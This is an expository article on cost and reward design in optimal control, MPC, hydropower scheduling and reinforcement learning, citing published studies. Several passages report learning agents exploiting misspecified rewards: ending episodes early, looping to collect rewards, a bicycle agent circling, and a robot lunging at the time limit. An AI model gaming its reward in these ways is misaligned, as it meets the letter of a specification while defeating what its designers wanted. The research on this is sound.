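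Real thrusters have a minimum force, here 0.544 newtons. One way to deliver less is to fire two opposing thrusters and use the difference. A net force of 0.1 newtons then takes at least 0.644 newtons one way and 0.544 the other, which uses about twelve times the fuel of 0.1 newtons alone. The quadratic controller issued many such small commands, and its delta-v rose to 3.23, against 0.71 to 0.91 for LASSO. When Hartley and colleagues instead rounded small commands down to zero, a simple fix outside the cost function, the two controllers used almost the same amount of fuel.

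A pure L1 cost penalizes fuel in the right units, but it did much worse than either, with a delta-v between 1.77 and 9.82, and it missed the accuracy target in 13 of 20 cases. It also used absolute values for tracking errors, and such costs need very careful tuning to avoid overreacting or doing nothing.

### Moving from the square to the fuel

Solvers can start with the easy problem and change it gradually into the one the designer wants solved, a technique called continuation. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo (2016), in *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks*, do this for simulated Moon landings. Leaving out scaling factors, their running cost on thrust is

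(1 − α)u² + α|u|.

The solver first solves the problem at α = 0, where the cost is quadratic. It then raises α slightly, uses the previous solution as its first guess for the new problem, and repeats until α = 1.

In the rest-to-rest example without a thrust limit, raising α makes the craft coast in the middle of the journey. If it coasts for a fraction c of the time, the fuel used is 6/(2 + c) times d/T. This falls from 3 metres per second with no coasting to 2.4 when the craft coasts for half the time, and approaches 2 as the burns shrink to impulses.

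Orekit, a software library for flight dynamics, offers the same approach. In its documentation, *Indirect approach for optimal control in Orekit* (Serra, 2025) describes the fuel cost as difficult to solve in practice and the squared cost as suboptimal for fuel. The library adds a smoothing penalty to the fuel cost, and the user reduces the penalty's weight from 1 towards 0. Tafazzol and colleagues instead replace the jump between off and full thrust with an S-shaped curve, which they make steeper in stages.

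*An Efficient iLQR Algorithm for Optimal Control with Bounded States and Inputs* (Abhijeet, Hejmadi and Chakravorty, 2026) adds penalties that rise steeply near the limits on thrust and state, then shrinks these penalties towards zero. They also help the solver while the engine is off, when a fuel cost may have little or no curvature. A designer who stops any of these methods early is still using a proxy for fuel, and should calculate ∫|u| dt for the finished plan rather than rely on the smoothed cost.

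### Fuel as a terminal cost

Fuel use can also be written as a terminal cost. If the model includes the craft's mass m, the mass falls at a rate equal to thrust divided by exhaust speed. Since the starting mass is fixed, minimising the propellant burned is the same as maximising the final mass. Tafazzol and colleagues give both versions, and in the second the entire cost is −m(T). This is the conversion with an extra state variable described earlier, but here the extra variable is a physical quantity that can be measured. The calculated final mass still depends on the model, so a wrong exhaust speed would make it inaccurate.

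Arenas-Uribe, Poonawala and Hoagg (2025), in *Geometric Conditions for Lossless Convexification in Linear Optimal Control with Discrete-Valued Inputs*, use the terminal form for thrusters that can only be off or fully on. The time needed to search every on-off combination grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so they let each thruster fire at any level between off and full, which gives a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. They prove that, for linear dynamics and under certain conditions on the system and the available thrusts, the best solution to this easier problem uses only the permitted values.

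In a simulated rendezvous from about 520 metres away, a laptop solved the problem in 0.29 seconds. The computed thrusts differed from the permitted values by 0.2 per cent of full thrust on average. For comparison, a NASA landing project requires a guidance update every 3 seconds. Speed is no longer a strong reason to use the square for problems of this kind, though it still is for long, nonlinear transfers.

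### When the square is what the designer wants

For some engines, the squared-thrust term does measure fuel use. *A Novel Approach for Optimal Trajectory Design with Multiple Operation Modes* (2019) models an electric engine that can vary its exhaust speed c. At power P and efficiency η, its thrust is 2ηP/c and its propellant flow is 2ηP/c². The flow therefore equals the thrust squared divided by 2ηP, so at fixed power, a controller that minimises ∫u² dt also minimises propellant use.

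Torres (2014) compared minimum-fuel and minimum-energy controllers for turning a vehicle and found that which was more efficient depended on the type of actuator. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo keep a squared turning-rate term even in their final, fuel-optimal cost, to represent the power used by a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the craft.

A designer may also want gentle actuation for its own sake, for example to avoid shaking a flexible structure or jolting a passenger. The square suits this aim because it penalises a strong push more than a weak one that lasts longer. The designer should then label the term a penalty on harsh actuation and set its weight by how much gentleness matters. Continuous weak thrust is not always gentle on a spacecraft, though. Leomanni and colleagues note that thrusting can interfere with onboard sensors and that many engines cannot be throttled.

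### How large the gap can become

The 50 per cent excess is specific to the rest-to-rest problem. Suppose a craft's thrust must produce a certain total effect within 100 seconds, and thrust is ten times as effective during one of those seconds. Under the fuel-saving plan, the craft fires only in that second. Under the quadratic plan, it fires throughout, ten times harder in that second than in the others, and burns about 5.5 times as much fuel.

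The quadratic plan's extra fuel use is still limited. Suppose the fuel-optimal plan fires at full thrust A for a fraction f of the total time T and is otherwise off. It burns fAT, and its squared cost is fA²T. The quadratic plan minimises squared cost, so its squared cost can be no higher. An inequality that Serra uses to relate the two costs shows that a plan's fuel is at most the square root of the product of T and its squared cost. The quadratic plan therefore burns at most AT√f, which is 1/√f times the minimum. If the fuel-optimal plan fires for a quarter of the time, the quadratic plan burns at most twice the minimum. If it fires for 1 per cent of the time, as in the 100-second example, the limit is 10 times the minimum.

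A better solver does not widen the gap beyond this limit, whereas with some other proxies the harm grows without bound as optimisation improves. In the rest-to-rest problem, perfectly minimising the square uses 3d/T of fuel. But the limit applies only if ∫|u| dt measures the fuel used. It did not apply in the Mars simulation with opposing thrusters, because the commanded thrust did not include the propellant that the two thrusters burned against each other.

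## What does the terminal cost do, and what happens when it is missing or incomplete?

A fuel term measures the fuel used during a manoeuvre. What happens afterwards can affect the plan only through the terminal cost or a constraint on the final state. A designer who leaves out both is in effect treating every final state as equally good.

### A stand-in for everything after the horizon

In one example, a system in state x moves to x + u when the controller applies control u. Each step has a running cost of x² + u², which control engineers call the stage cost. The controller should bring x to zero without using too much control.

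With a one-step horizon and no terminal cost, the controller never moves the system. It can't change the current state, so it can't reduce the x² part of the cost, and it minimises the u² part by choosing u = 0. The same calculation at every later step gives u = 0 again.

Now add a terminal cost of px² on the state that the step leads to. The controller minimises

x² + u² + p(x + u)²,

which gives u = −px/(1 + p) and a minimum of x² times 1 + p/(1 + p). If px² is the true cost-to-go, planning one step further must leave p unchanged, so

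p = 1 + p/(1 + p), or p² = p + 1.

The positive solution is p ≈ 1.618. The one-step controller then applies u = −0.618x, exactly as a controller with an unlimited horizon would, and x shrinks to 38 per cent of its previous value at each step.

A longer horizon can have much of the same effect as a terminal cost. Without a terminal cost, a two-step planner applies −0.5x, a three-step planner −0.6x and a four-step planner −0.615x. Each extra step covers a little more of the future that the terminal cost would have summarised. *Model predictive control with stage cost shaping inspired by reinforcement learning* (2019) describes the terminal function as the infinite tail of stage costs.

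### The stability condition

MPC theory asks for less than the exact cost-to-go. In some region around the target, there must be a feedback rule under which the terminal cost F falls at each step by at least the stage cost:

F(next state) − F(x) ≤ −L(x, u).

The rule must also keep the system inside the region and within its control limits, and every plan must end in the region. The controller never has to apply this rule, because the proof only requires it to exist.

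The proof compares the costs of two successive plans. After applying the first control of its plan, the controller could keep the rest and add one step of the feedback rule at the end. This candidate plan leaves out the first step's cost and includes the added step's cost, but the terminal cost falls by at least as much as the added step costs. The candidate's total cost is therefore lower than the old plan's by at least the stage cost just incurred, and the best new plan's cost is no higher than the candidate's. The planned cost keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so the stage costs must approach zero. If the stage cost is zero only at the target, the system approaches the target.

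In the example, px² meets the condition when p is 1.618 or more. These are the results for a one-step controller starting at x = 1:

| p | Control | Meets the condition | Total cost over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | unlimited |
| 1 | −0.5x | no | 1.67 |
| 1.618 | −0.618x | yes | 1.62 |
| 10 | −0.909x | yes | 1.84 |
| 100 | −0.990x | yes | 1.98 |

At p = 1 the controller does not satisfy the condition, but it still brings x to zero at a cost only 3 per cent above the minimum. At p = 10 it satisfies the condition, and the cost is 14 per cent above the minimum. So the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, and it predicts performance poorly. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021) finds the same trade-off for nonlinear systems. A suitable terminal cost allows a shorter horizon, but one that is too large worsens performance, and some MPC methods recommend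 a large terminal cost without analysing that effect.

Leomanni and colleagues met this problem in their spacecraft controller, where they wanted the smallest possible terminal weight to save fuel. Four ways of constructing the weight met the condition, but they gave magnitudes from 157 to 1,190. The condition also ruled out a quadratic terminal cost for their norm-based controllers. In one dimension, for example, a stage cost of |x| is 0.01 at x = 0.01, but a terminal cost of x² is 0.0001, so it cannot fall by the required 0.01. A designer who changes the running terms from squares to absolute values therefore has to change the terminal cost as well.

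The guarantee is that, under the modelled dynamics, the controller converges to the target the designer wrote down, even if that target is wrong.

### Vehicles that never start to park

Many designers omit the terminal cost and rely on a long horizon. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) gives conditions under which this works, with a bound on how far the resulting cost can exceed the optimum. It also notes that for some systems with a quadratic stage cost, no finite horizon ensures stability.

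Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles*, studied vehicles that cannot move sideways, such as cars and robots with trailers. The controller had a quadratic running cost on the distance from the parking position and no terminal cost. They proved that for every horizon, there are positions close to the goal from which the controller never starts to move.

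A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the vehicle points the right way but is a small distance y to one side of its target. To shift sideways, it has to turn by some angle and drive some distance, and the shift is about the product of the two. The squared penalty on these temporary errors is smallest when each is about √y, which makes the penalty about y. Staying put costs y² per second, so moving lowers the total cost only if the horizon is longer than about 1/y seconds. That is about 100 seconds at y = 0.01 and 1,000 seconds at y = 0.001.

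Rosenfelder and colleagues address this with a running cost that uses different exponents, so that near the goal it penalises sideways errors more heavily than errors the vehicle can correct directly. If the sideways error y is squared and the other errors and the controls are raised to the fourth power, the cost of the manoeuvre is also about y², and one horizon can be long enough for every small y. They tested some of these controllers on real robots, including one with a trailer.

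A terminal cost is hard to design for these vehicles. Krendelsberger, Krauspenhaar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control*, explain that the usual construction starts from a linearised model, which generally does not work here, so researchers have had to design terminal conditions by hand for each system. They present a shorter, systematic way to derive the mixed exponents and demonstrate it on a simulated articulated vehicle. The stability guarantee is local, so it covers only starting points near the goal.

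### A final state that is only partly specified

A designer can also specify part of the final state and forget the rest. Suppose a mass starts at rest and must be at distance d at time T. The cost is ∫u² dt, where u is the acceleration, and the designer has not specified the final speed.

The condition on distance is the same as in the rest-to-rest problem, ∫(T − t)u dt = d. Earlier pushes have more effect, and the plan with the lowest cost pushes in proportion to that effect, so u = a(T − t). Putting this into the condition gives aT³/3 = d, and therefore a = 3d/T³. The final speed and the cost are

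v(T) = aT²/2 = 3d/(2T), and ∫u² dt = a²T³/3 = 3d²/T³.

The mass arrives at 1.5 times its average speed, which is d/T. The straight-line plan found earlier for the spacecraft, which also stops on arrival, costs 12d²/T³. Leaving out the final speed reduces the cost by three quarters.

The spacecraft that covers 600 metres in 600 seconds arrives at 1.5 metres per second, far too fast for docking. Pontryagin's method gives the same result through the rate it attaches to each state variable. At the end of the horizon, the rate for an unconstrained variable must equal the slope of the terminal cost, which is zero if there is no such cost. Here, this transversality condition makes the acceleration fall to zero at time T, when the stopping plan brakes hardest.

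A terminal cost of w·v(T)² multiplies the arrival speed by 4/(4 + wT). With w = 0.01 the spacecraft arrives at 0.6 metres per second, and with w = 1 at about 1 centimetre per second.

### What is left in the reservoir

The terminal cost may also omit a stock that someone will need later. Suppose a reservoir holds enough water to generate 100 megawatt-hours, and electricity sells for 40 per megawatt-hour this week and 60 next week. If a scheduler's horizon ends this week and its cost assigns no value to leftover water, it releases everything and earns 4,000. Keeping the water until next week would have earned 6,000. The scheduler would empty the reservoir even at a price of 1, and it would drain a battery for the same reason.

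Hydropower planners build their models to prevent this. *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) describes a model with no cost for the time after its horizon. Every reservoir must finish at its starting level, because otherwise the model would use up all the water at the end to avoid the cost of running thermal plants. *Pumped-Storage Hydropower Scheduling* (2026) fixes the final level in the same way.

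Another method is to plan further ahead than necessary. *Penalty-Free SDDP* (2025) does this for 75 reservoirs in a model inspired by the Brazilian power system. It adds a buffer year to a 4.5-year horizon to reduce what it calls the "End of the World" effect. The reservoirs can still run down, but mostly in the extra year.

The more flexible correction is a water value. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) defines it as the estimated future net revenue from one more unit of stored water. This is the negative of the slope of the cost-to-go with respect to stored volume. With a water value of 60 per megawatt-hour, the scheduler in the example keeps its water when the price is 40 and sells when it rises to 80. With a fixed target of a full reservoir, it would keep the water even at a price of 500.

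*Daily Generation Scheduling* (2022) uses the simplest form of the correction, a constant value per unit multiplied by the change in the reservoir's content. A constant tends to produce all-or-nothing plans because it values every stored unit equally. In practice, the last unit in a nearly full reservoir is worth less because it may spill.

*Large-scale hydropower models in StochasticPrograms.jl* (2021) calculates a value for stored water that can vary with the volumes stored. It solves a week-long planning problem, extracts a set of linear limits on what the stored water could earn, and adds them to the day-ahead problem. *Multiscale Stochastic Simulation of the US Pacific Northwest* (2020) does something similar over a year, calculating a future-cost function week by week and passing it to more detailed short-term models. According to that paper, the technique is part of Brazil's official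 planning process and is widely used in Norway, Canada and New Zealand.

Where reservoirs feed one another, water in the upper one can generate power more than once. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) counts the energy each unit of water can generate, including downstream, and multiplies it by the average price over the horizon. *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* (2024), a study of Portland General Electric's system, estimates the most power the reservoirs could generate in the later period. It simplifies that period to two phases, in which each reservoir first holds its water and then releases it.

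All these values are estimates, and errors can affect the plan in either direction. *Large-scale hydropower models in StochasticPrograms.jl* points out that a low value can lead a producer to generate too much and sell the excess, while a high value can lead it to save water and buy electricity to meet orders it has already accepted. In an extreme case, the one-year model in *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) valued leftover water as if the plant could turn it into electricity at the generator's design speed with no running costs. The penalty for ending the year with less water was therefore larger than what the plant could earn by using it, so every optimal plan ended with the dam full.

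### When the controller can end the task

In Liberzon's general problem, the final time may be fixed or free. If it is free, the controller can lower its running cost by finishing early, so its behaviour can depend on which ways of finishing are available.

Suppose a vehicle is 200 steps from its goal, each step costs 1, and a crash ends the task with a penalty of 100. Driving to the goal costs 200 and crashing at once costs 100, so crashing is optimal. The same holds from any starting point more than 100 steps away. The designer may have thought a penalty of 100 was severe when testing the vehicle on trips of 20 steps.

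If every plan has the same number of steps, adding a constant to each step's cost doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan's total changes by the same amount. If the number of steps can vary, a positive constant favours shorter plans and a negative constant favours longer ones. For example, if each step has a cost of −1 and arrival has a cost of zero, the best plan is never to arrive.

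*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never positive, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available, and if they are never negative, it avoids such actions. This is because death has an implicit reward of zero, which stays at zero when the designer shifts all the other rewards.

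Real learning programs have shown both tendencies. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined a family of methods that learn by imitating demonstrations. A second program, the discriminator, scores how closely each step resembles the demonstrations, and the reward depends on that score. Existing versions implicitly assigned zero reward to everything after the episode ended.

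One common reward formula can produce positive or negative rewards. Early in training the rewards tend to be negative, because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the demonstrator. Kostrikov and colleagues report that, instead of imitating the demonstrator, agents then commonly ended the episode early, which avoided further penalties.

Another reward formula is always positive, and it favours delay. In the paper's example, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which earns about 0.77 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing earns about 1.06, although the backward step itself earns almost nothing.

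Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the ending, which amounts to learning the missing terminal cost. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this does not handle tasks with several possible endings when only some of them complete the task. The vehicle, for example, would need different values for arrival and a crash.

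The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes two tasks in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task. A researcher who ran only the −1 task could mistake this bias for successful learning.

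### Time limits and discounting

Training programs usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. When its inputs included the time remaining, it learned to hop along and then throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". This is the right behaviour if the task is to get as far as possible before time runs out, but the wrong one if the robot is supposed to keep going, because it falls over.

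For tasks that should continue, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the last state when time runs out. This estimate acts as a terminal cost. They add nothing when the episode really ends, such as when the robot falls. Trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from this change, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit. It adds that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

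Discounting can change the best plan too. With a discount factor γ, driving the vehicle 200 steps to its goal costs

(1 − γ²⁰⁰)/(1 − γ),

while an immediate crash still costs 100:

| γ | Cost of driving to the goal | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | crash |
| 0.999 | 181 | crash |
| 0.99 | 87 | drive |

At γ = 0.99, even an endless journey costs only 100. The lower discount factor happens to help here, but it also means that a crash penalty of 100 counts as only 13 when the crash is 200 steps away.

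Pardo and colleagues note that a discount factor γ below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, and that researchers commonly use one even for tasks of fixed length, where the sum is finite anyway. Even when γ is chosen for mathematical convenience, it affects which behaviour is optimal, so it is as much a part of the specification as the crash penalty.

### Distance to the goal, along the way or only at the end

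A designer who wants a robot to reach a place can penalize its distance from the goal at every step or only at the end of the plan. These two costs can rank plans differently, unlike converted forms of a single cost, which all produce the same ranking.

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a grid and the goal is four squares ahead. A thin wall stands directly in front of the robot, and it has to go three squares sideways to get past. The table compares going round the wall with staying put, where the squared distance is always 16:

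| Moves | Squared distance after the last move | Sum so far, going round | Sum so far, staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 37 | 32 |
| 3 | 25 | 62 | 48 |
| 4 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| 5 | 13 | 93 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 | 101 | 96 |
| 7 | 5 | 106 | 112 |

If the cost counts the distance at every step, the robot stays behind the wall unless it plans at least seven moves ahead. If only the final distance counts, planning five moves ahead is enough, because the longer distances on the way round aren't counted. If the robot plans four or fewer moves ahead, it stays stuck with either cost.

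With the terminal form, a robot whose controller keeps replanning may never reach the goal. Once the robot can get there before the end of the horizon, it can wait for a step and still arrive in time, and after replanning it can wait again.

*EVORA* (2023), an off-road driving system, avoids this by measuring both costs in time. Its running cost is the time that passes until the vehicle reaches the goal. If a plan ends before that, the terminal cost adds an estimate of the time still needed, based on a default speed and the straight-line distance, which still ignores walls. Each second adds the same amount to the running cost, wherever the vehicle is and whether it is moving towards the goal, moving away or waiting.

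Fuke, Endo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation*, measured how often a simulated robot got round obstacles of three widths. Their standard controller charged for squared distance both along the way and at the end. The robot moved at up to 1 metre per second, and a horizon of 50 steps covered 5 seconds. They ran 24 starting conditions for each obstacle and counted the runs that reached the goal within 50 seconds without a collision:

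| Controller | Horizon (steps) | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 100% | 67% | 21% |
| Standard | 150 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| With a repulsive term | 50 | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| Following a route from a map | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tripling the horizon helped, but the robot still failed in most runs with the wide obstacle. The standard controller used distance in both the running cost and the terminal cost, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Some failures may also have come from the controller's search method. It tried 1,000 random variations of its plan at each step, and such a search becomes harder as the plan gets longer.

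The repulsive term in the third row pushes the robot away from the point where it would get stuck. The term worked well, but the paths were more than 20 per cent longer than those that followed a mapped route. Fuke and colleagues also had to supply the location of that point, and when they supplied a wrong location, the robot failed to reach the goal.

On the grid, a terminal cost equal to the number of moves still needed would solve the problem even with a one-move horizon. The robot starts ten moves from the goal by the shortest open route, and its first step sideways leaves nine. Fuke and colleagues' map-based controller used similar information: a route around the obstacle, calculated by a separate program. The controller needed a complete map in advance, and with the wide obstacle each planning step took 0.57 seconds, compared with 0.045 seconds for the standard controller with the same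 horizon.

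## Why would a designer write a cost that is not what is wanted?

The robot that stays behind the wall does badly even by its own cost. Going round adds a total of 109 in squared distance, and nothing more after arrival. Staying put adds 16 per move, or 1,600 over a hundred moves. The controller misses this difference because its horizon is too short. Even a designer who wants exactly what the cost measures could therefore get a lower total of it by giving the controller a different cost.

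Designers sometimes write a cost that differs from the intended one for convenience, as with squared thrust. The differences discussed here instead compensate for a planner's short horizon, wrong model or limited search.

### A different weight for each planner

In the earlier system, which moves from x to x + u with a running cost of x² + u², a two-step planner without a terminal cost applies −0.5x. From x = 1, its total cost over time is 1.67, against a minimum of 1.62. If the designer writes 1.618x² + u² instead, the planner's second control is still zero. Its first minimises u² + 1.618(x + u)², which gives −0.618x, the best control under the original cost.

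The correction suits only this planner. A three-step planner needs a weight of about 1.10. A planner with an unlimited horizon needs a weight of 1. If it keeps the weight of 1.618, it applies −0.70x, for a total of 1.64. Replacing the planner with a better one would therefore require a new cost.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a general problem. They start from a learning agent A, a set of reward functions it could use, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history h. The optimal reward function is

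r* = the reward r with the highest average F(h), when A learns from r in those environments.

F represents what the designer wants, and r is what the agent receives. They need not be alike. Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this the optimal reward problem in *Strong Mitigation*.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions in a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned at random with a probability of 0.1 per step. Many reward functions produced more fitness than any based on hunger alone, and all of these better functions penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. With a much larger reward for not being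 thirsty, the agent drank often and ate too little.

A learner with unlimited time would work out the value of water from the food it leads to. The thirst penalty gives a learner with a finite lifetime that information at the start.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's limits. Their agent searched three corridors for a worm, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared elsewhere. They added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place. With the best mix of bonus and food reward, an agent sometimes did as well as one that planned two steps further ahead on food reward alone. The bonus made no difference at a planning depth of zero, where the agent acts at random, or at eight and above, where it can always plan all the way to the worm.

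In a second experiment the agent could plan far ahead but could not see the worm until it stood on it:

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Rewarded mostly for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Able to keep track of places already searched | 0.1153 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate almost nothing. Its model had no record of which corridors it had already searched, so it could not plan a systematic search. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Someone reading those weights would conclude that the designer cared little about how many worms the agent ate.

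Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's, so designers should have less reason to use a different one as agents improve. A designer also has to find the different reward, which the researchers did in these experiments by running the agent many times in the environment where it would be judged. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, a later paper by the same three researchers, criticises earlier methods for not using the agent's experience during its lifetime.

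### Surrogate costs for a simulated car

Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, applied the idea to driving. They distinguish the trajectory that MPC plans from the one the car follows after replanning at every step. Minimising the true cost gives a planned trajectory with a low true cost, but the designer wants the trajectory the car follows to have a low true cost.

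Their true cost was a weighted sum of terms for speed, collisions, leaving the road and position relative to the lanes. The planner looked 5 steps ahead in tasks of 15 or 20 steps. To find a surrogate, the researchers kept the terms and changed the weights. A search program proposed a set of weights, the car drove the whole task with them in simulation, and the program recorded the true cost of the drive. The program repeated this with new weights near the better ones until it had tried 85 sets.

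| Scenario | Planner's weakness | Main changes in the surrogate | Reduction in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | Horizon too short to show the benefit of changing lanes | Penalises the centre of the current lane | 86% |
| Merging right, with a car in the way | Search finds only plans close to its first guess | Lowers the collision penalty, raises the penalty for being far from the right lane | 24% |
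| Slow car between two lanes | Plan ignores what the car will learn before it replans | Lowers the penalty for driving on the line, raises the penalty for low speed | 49% |

In the third scenario, the human driver will move into one of the lanes, but which one is not known in advance. Under the true cost, the car slowed down and picked a lane at once. Under the surrogate cost, it kept its speed and waited until the other car had moved. The planner still had no way to represent waiting for information, but the surrogate's weights gave waiting the lowest cost.

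Jain and colleagues also simulated a crosswind but left it out of the planner's model. The search found surrogates that lowered the true cost in all three scenarios, to about the level reached without wind. However, the search tested candidates in the windy simulation, so its results reflected the real dynamics even though the planner's model did not.

In the first scenario, the obvious alternative to the surrogate is a better terminal cost. A learned terminal cost reduced the true cost by 60 per cent, or by 80 per cent with the surrogate added. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. However, the surrogate alone had achieved 86 per cent, so these results support adding the surrogate to a learned terminal cost but not the reverse.

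The surrogates for the first two scenarios also worked from new starting positions and speeds, even when they had been tuned on a single start. In the third, a surrogate tuned on fewer than five starts was often worse than the true cost. The lower collision penalty in the second scenario calls for similar caution. It helped because it let the planner's search pass through plans that came close to the other car, while the true cost, which was used to score the drives, still counted collisions. On a road unlike those used for tuning, the car would have the lower penalty without that check. A surrogate is best treated as evidence of what worked in certain situations. Inverse reward design, a method of inferring the intended objective, treats any written cost this way.

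### Correcting a wrong model through the cost

Jain and colleagues point out that, in theory, there is always a perfect surrogate, which penalizes any difference from the best controls. To write it, the designer must already know the best controls. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more informative result for planners whose model is wrong.

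Let V be the true cost-to-go, and let

Q(x, u) = L(x, u) + γ × (average of V at the real next state)

be the cost of applying u now and acting optimally afterwards. The best control minimises Q. Gros and Zanon give the planner V as its terminal cost and replace its running cost with

L̂(x, u) = Q(x, u) − γ × (average of V at the next state the model predicts).

Over one step, the planner adds γV at the predicted state back on, so the model's prediction cancels and it minimises Q itself. Over N steps, the same cancellation occurs between each step and the next, and the total becomes

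Q(x(0), u(0)) + the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of γ to the power k times [Q(x(k), u(k)) − V(x(k))].

Each bracket is zero for the best control and positive for any worse one. The best policy therefore minimises every term at once along any trajectory the model predicts.

In the small example, suppose the model treats the actuator as half as strong as it is, so it predicts x + 0.5u. An unlimited-horizon planner with this model and the original cost corrects too hard, at −0.78x, and its total is 1.69 instead of 1.62. The modified running cost works out at

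x² + 1.62xu + 2.21u².

With this and a terminal cost of 1.618x², the planner applies −0.618x at any horizon, although its predictions are as wrong as before.

The theorem requires V to be finite along the model's predicted trajectories under the best policy. If the designer drops the terminal cost and uses an unlimited horizon, the discounted value of V must also tend to zero along those trajectories. Gros and Zanon give an example where this fails. The real system again moves to x + u, the running cost is x² + 2u², and the best control is −0.5x. Their model predicts 2x + u, so under the best control its predicted state grows by half at each step. Given the modified cost, the standard solution method returns −1.33x, whose total cost on the real system is about 2.6 times the minimum.

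A larger obstacle is that L̂ contains Q and V, so a designer who could write it would already have solved the problem. Gros and Zanon therefore choose a cost with adjustable parameters and use reinforcement learning to tune them on the real system. They accept that in most practical cases no setting of the parameters reproduces L̂ exactly. In a simulated evaporation plant, the tuned controller lowered the cost by about 7 per cent compared with an earlier tuning method. It did so by keeping the product's concentration further above the quality limit, which left room for disturbances missing from the model. When the simulated plant matched the model, learning left the parameters almost unchanged.

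Changing the cost is not always the best remedy for a bad model. In their other example, the controller did better when learning could adjust the model as well as the cost and the constraints. The adjusted model did not converge to the real dynamics.

In *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024) examined which models give the best policy when the cost is left unchanged. One sufficient condition is that the average of V at the model's next state differs from the average at the real next state by the same constant for every state and control. If random noise of fixed strength acts on the small system, a model that ignores the noise meets this condition, because the noise adds the same amount to the average of 1.618x² everywhere. Near a ledge, such a model may not meet it, because a model that predicts only the average position can place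 a robot safely on the edge when half of the real outcomes are over it. Anand and colleagues conclude that the model that best fits the data need not give the best control.

V is still hard to obtain. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) starts from a feedback rule the designer already has. The rule must respect the constraints and be quick to evaluate, but it need not be optimal. Its cost-to-go is easier to obtain than V because no minimisation is involved.

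### The bicycle that rode in circles

In reinforcement learning, too, designers sometimes deliberately write a reward that differs from what they want. If the only reward comes at the goal, an untrained agent may never reach it and so have nothing to learn from. Reward shaping addresses this by adding smaller rewards along the way.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start. Suppose each metre of approach earns 1 and each metre of retreat carries no penalty. A circle 20 metres across, far from the goal, earns about 20 per lap. Riding 1,000 metres to the goal earns 1,000 once, so without discounting the agent earns more by circling for over fifty laps.

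Charging 1 for each metre of retreat makes every lap worth zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this remedy in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Over N steps, with the usual discounting, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

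The terms between the start and the end cancel, as they do when a terminal cost is converted into a running one, and the starting term is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the last term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, so the best policy is unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

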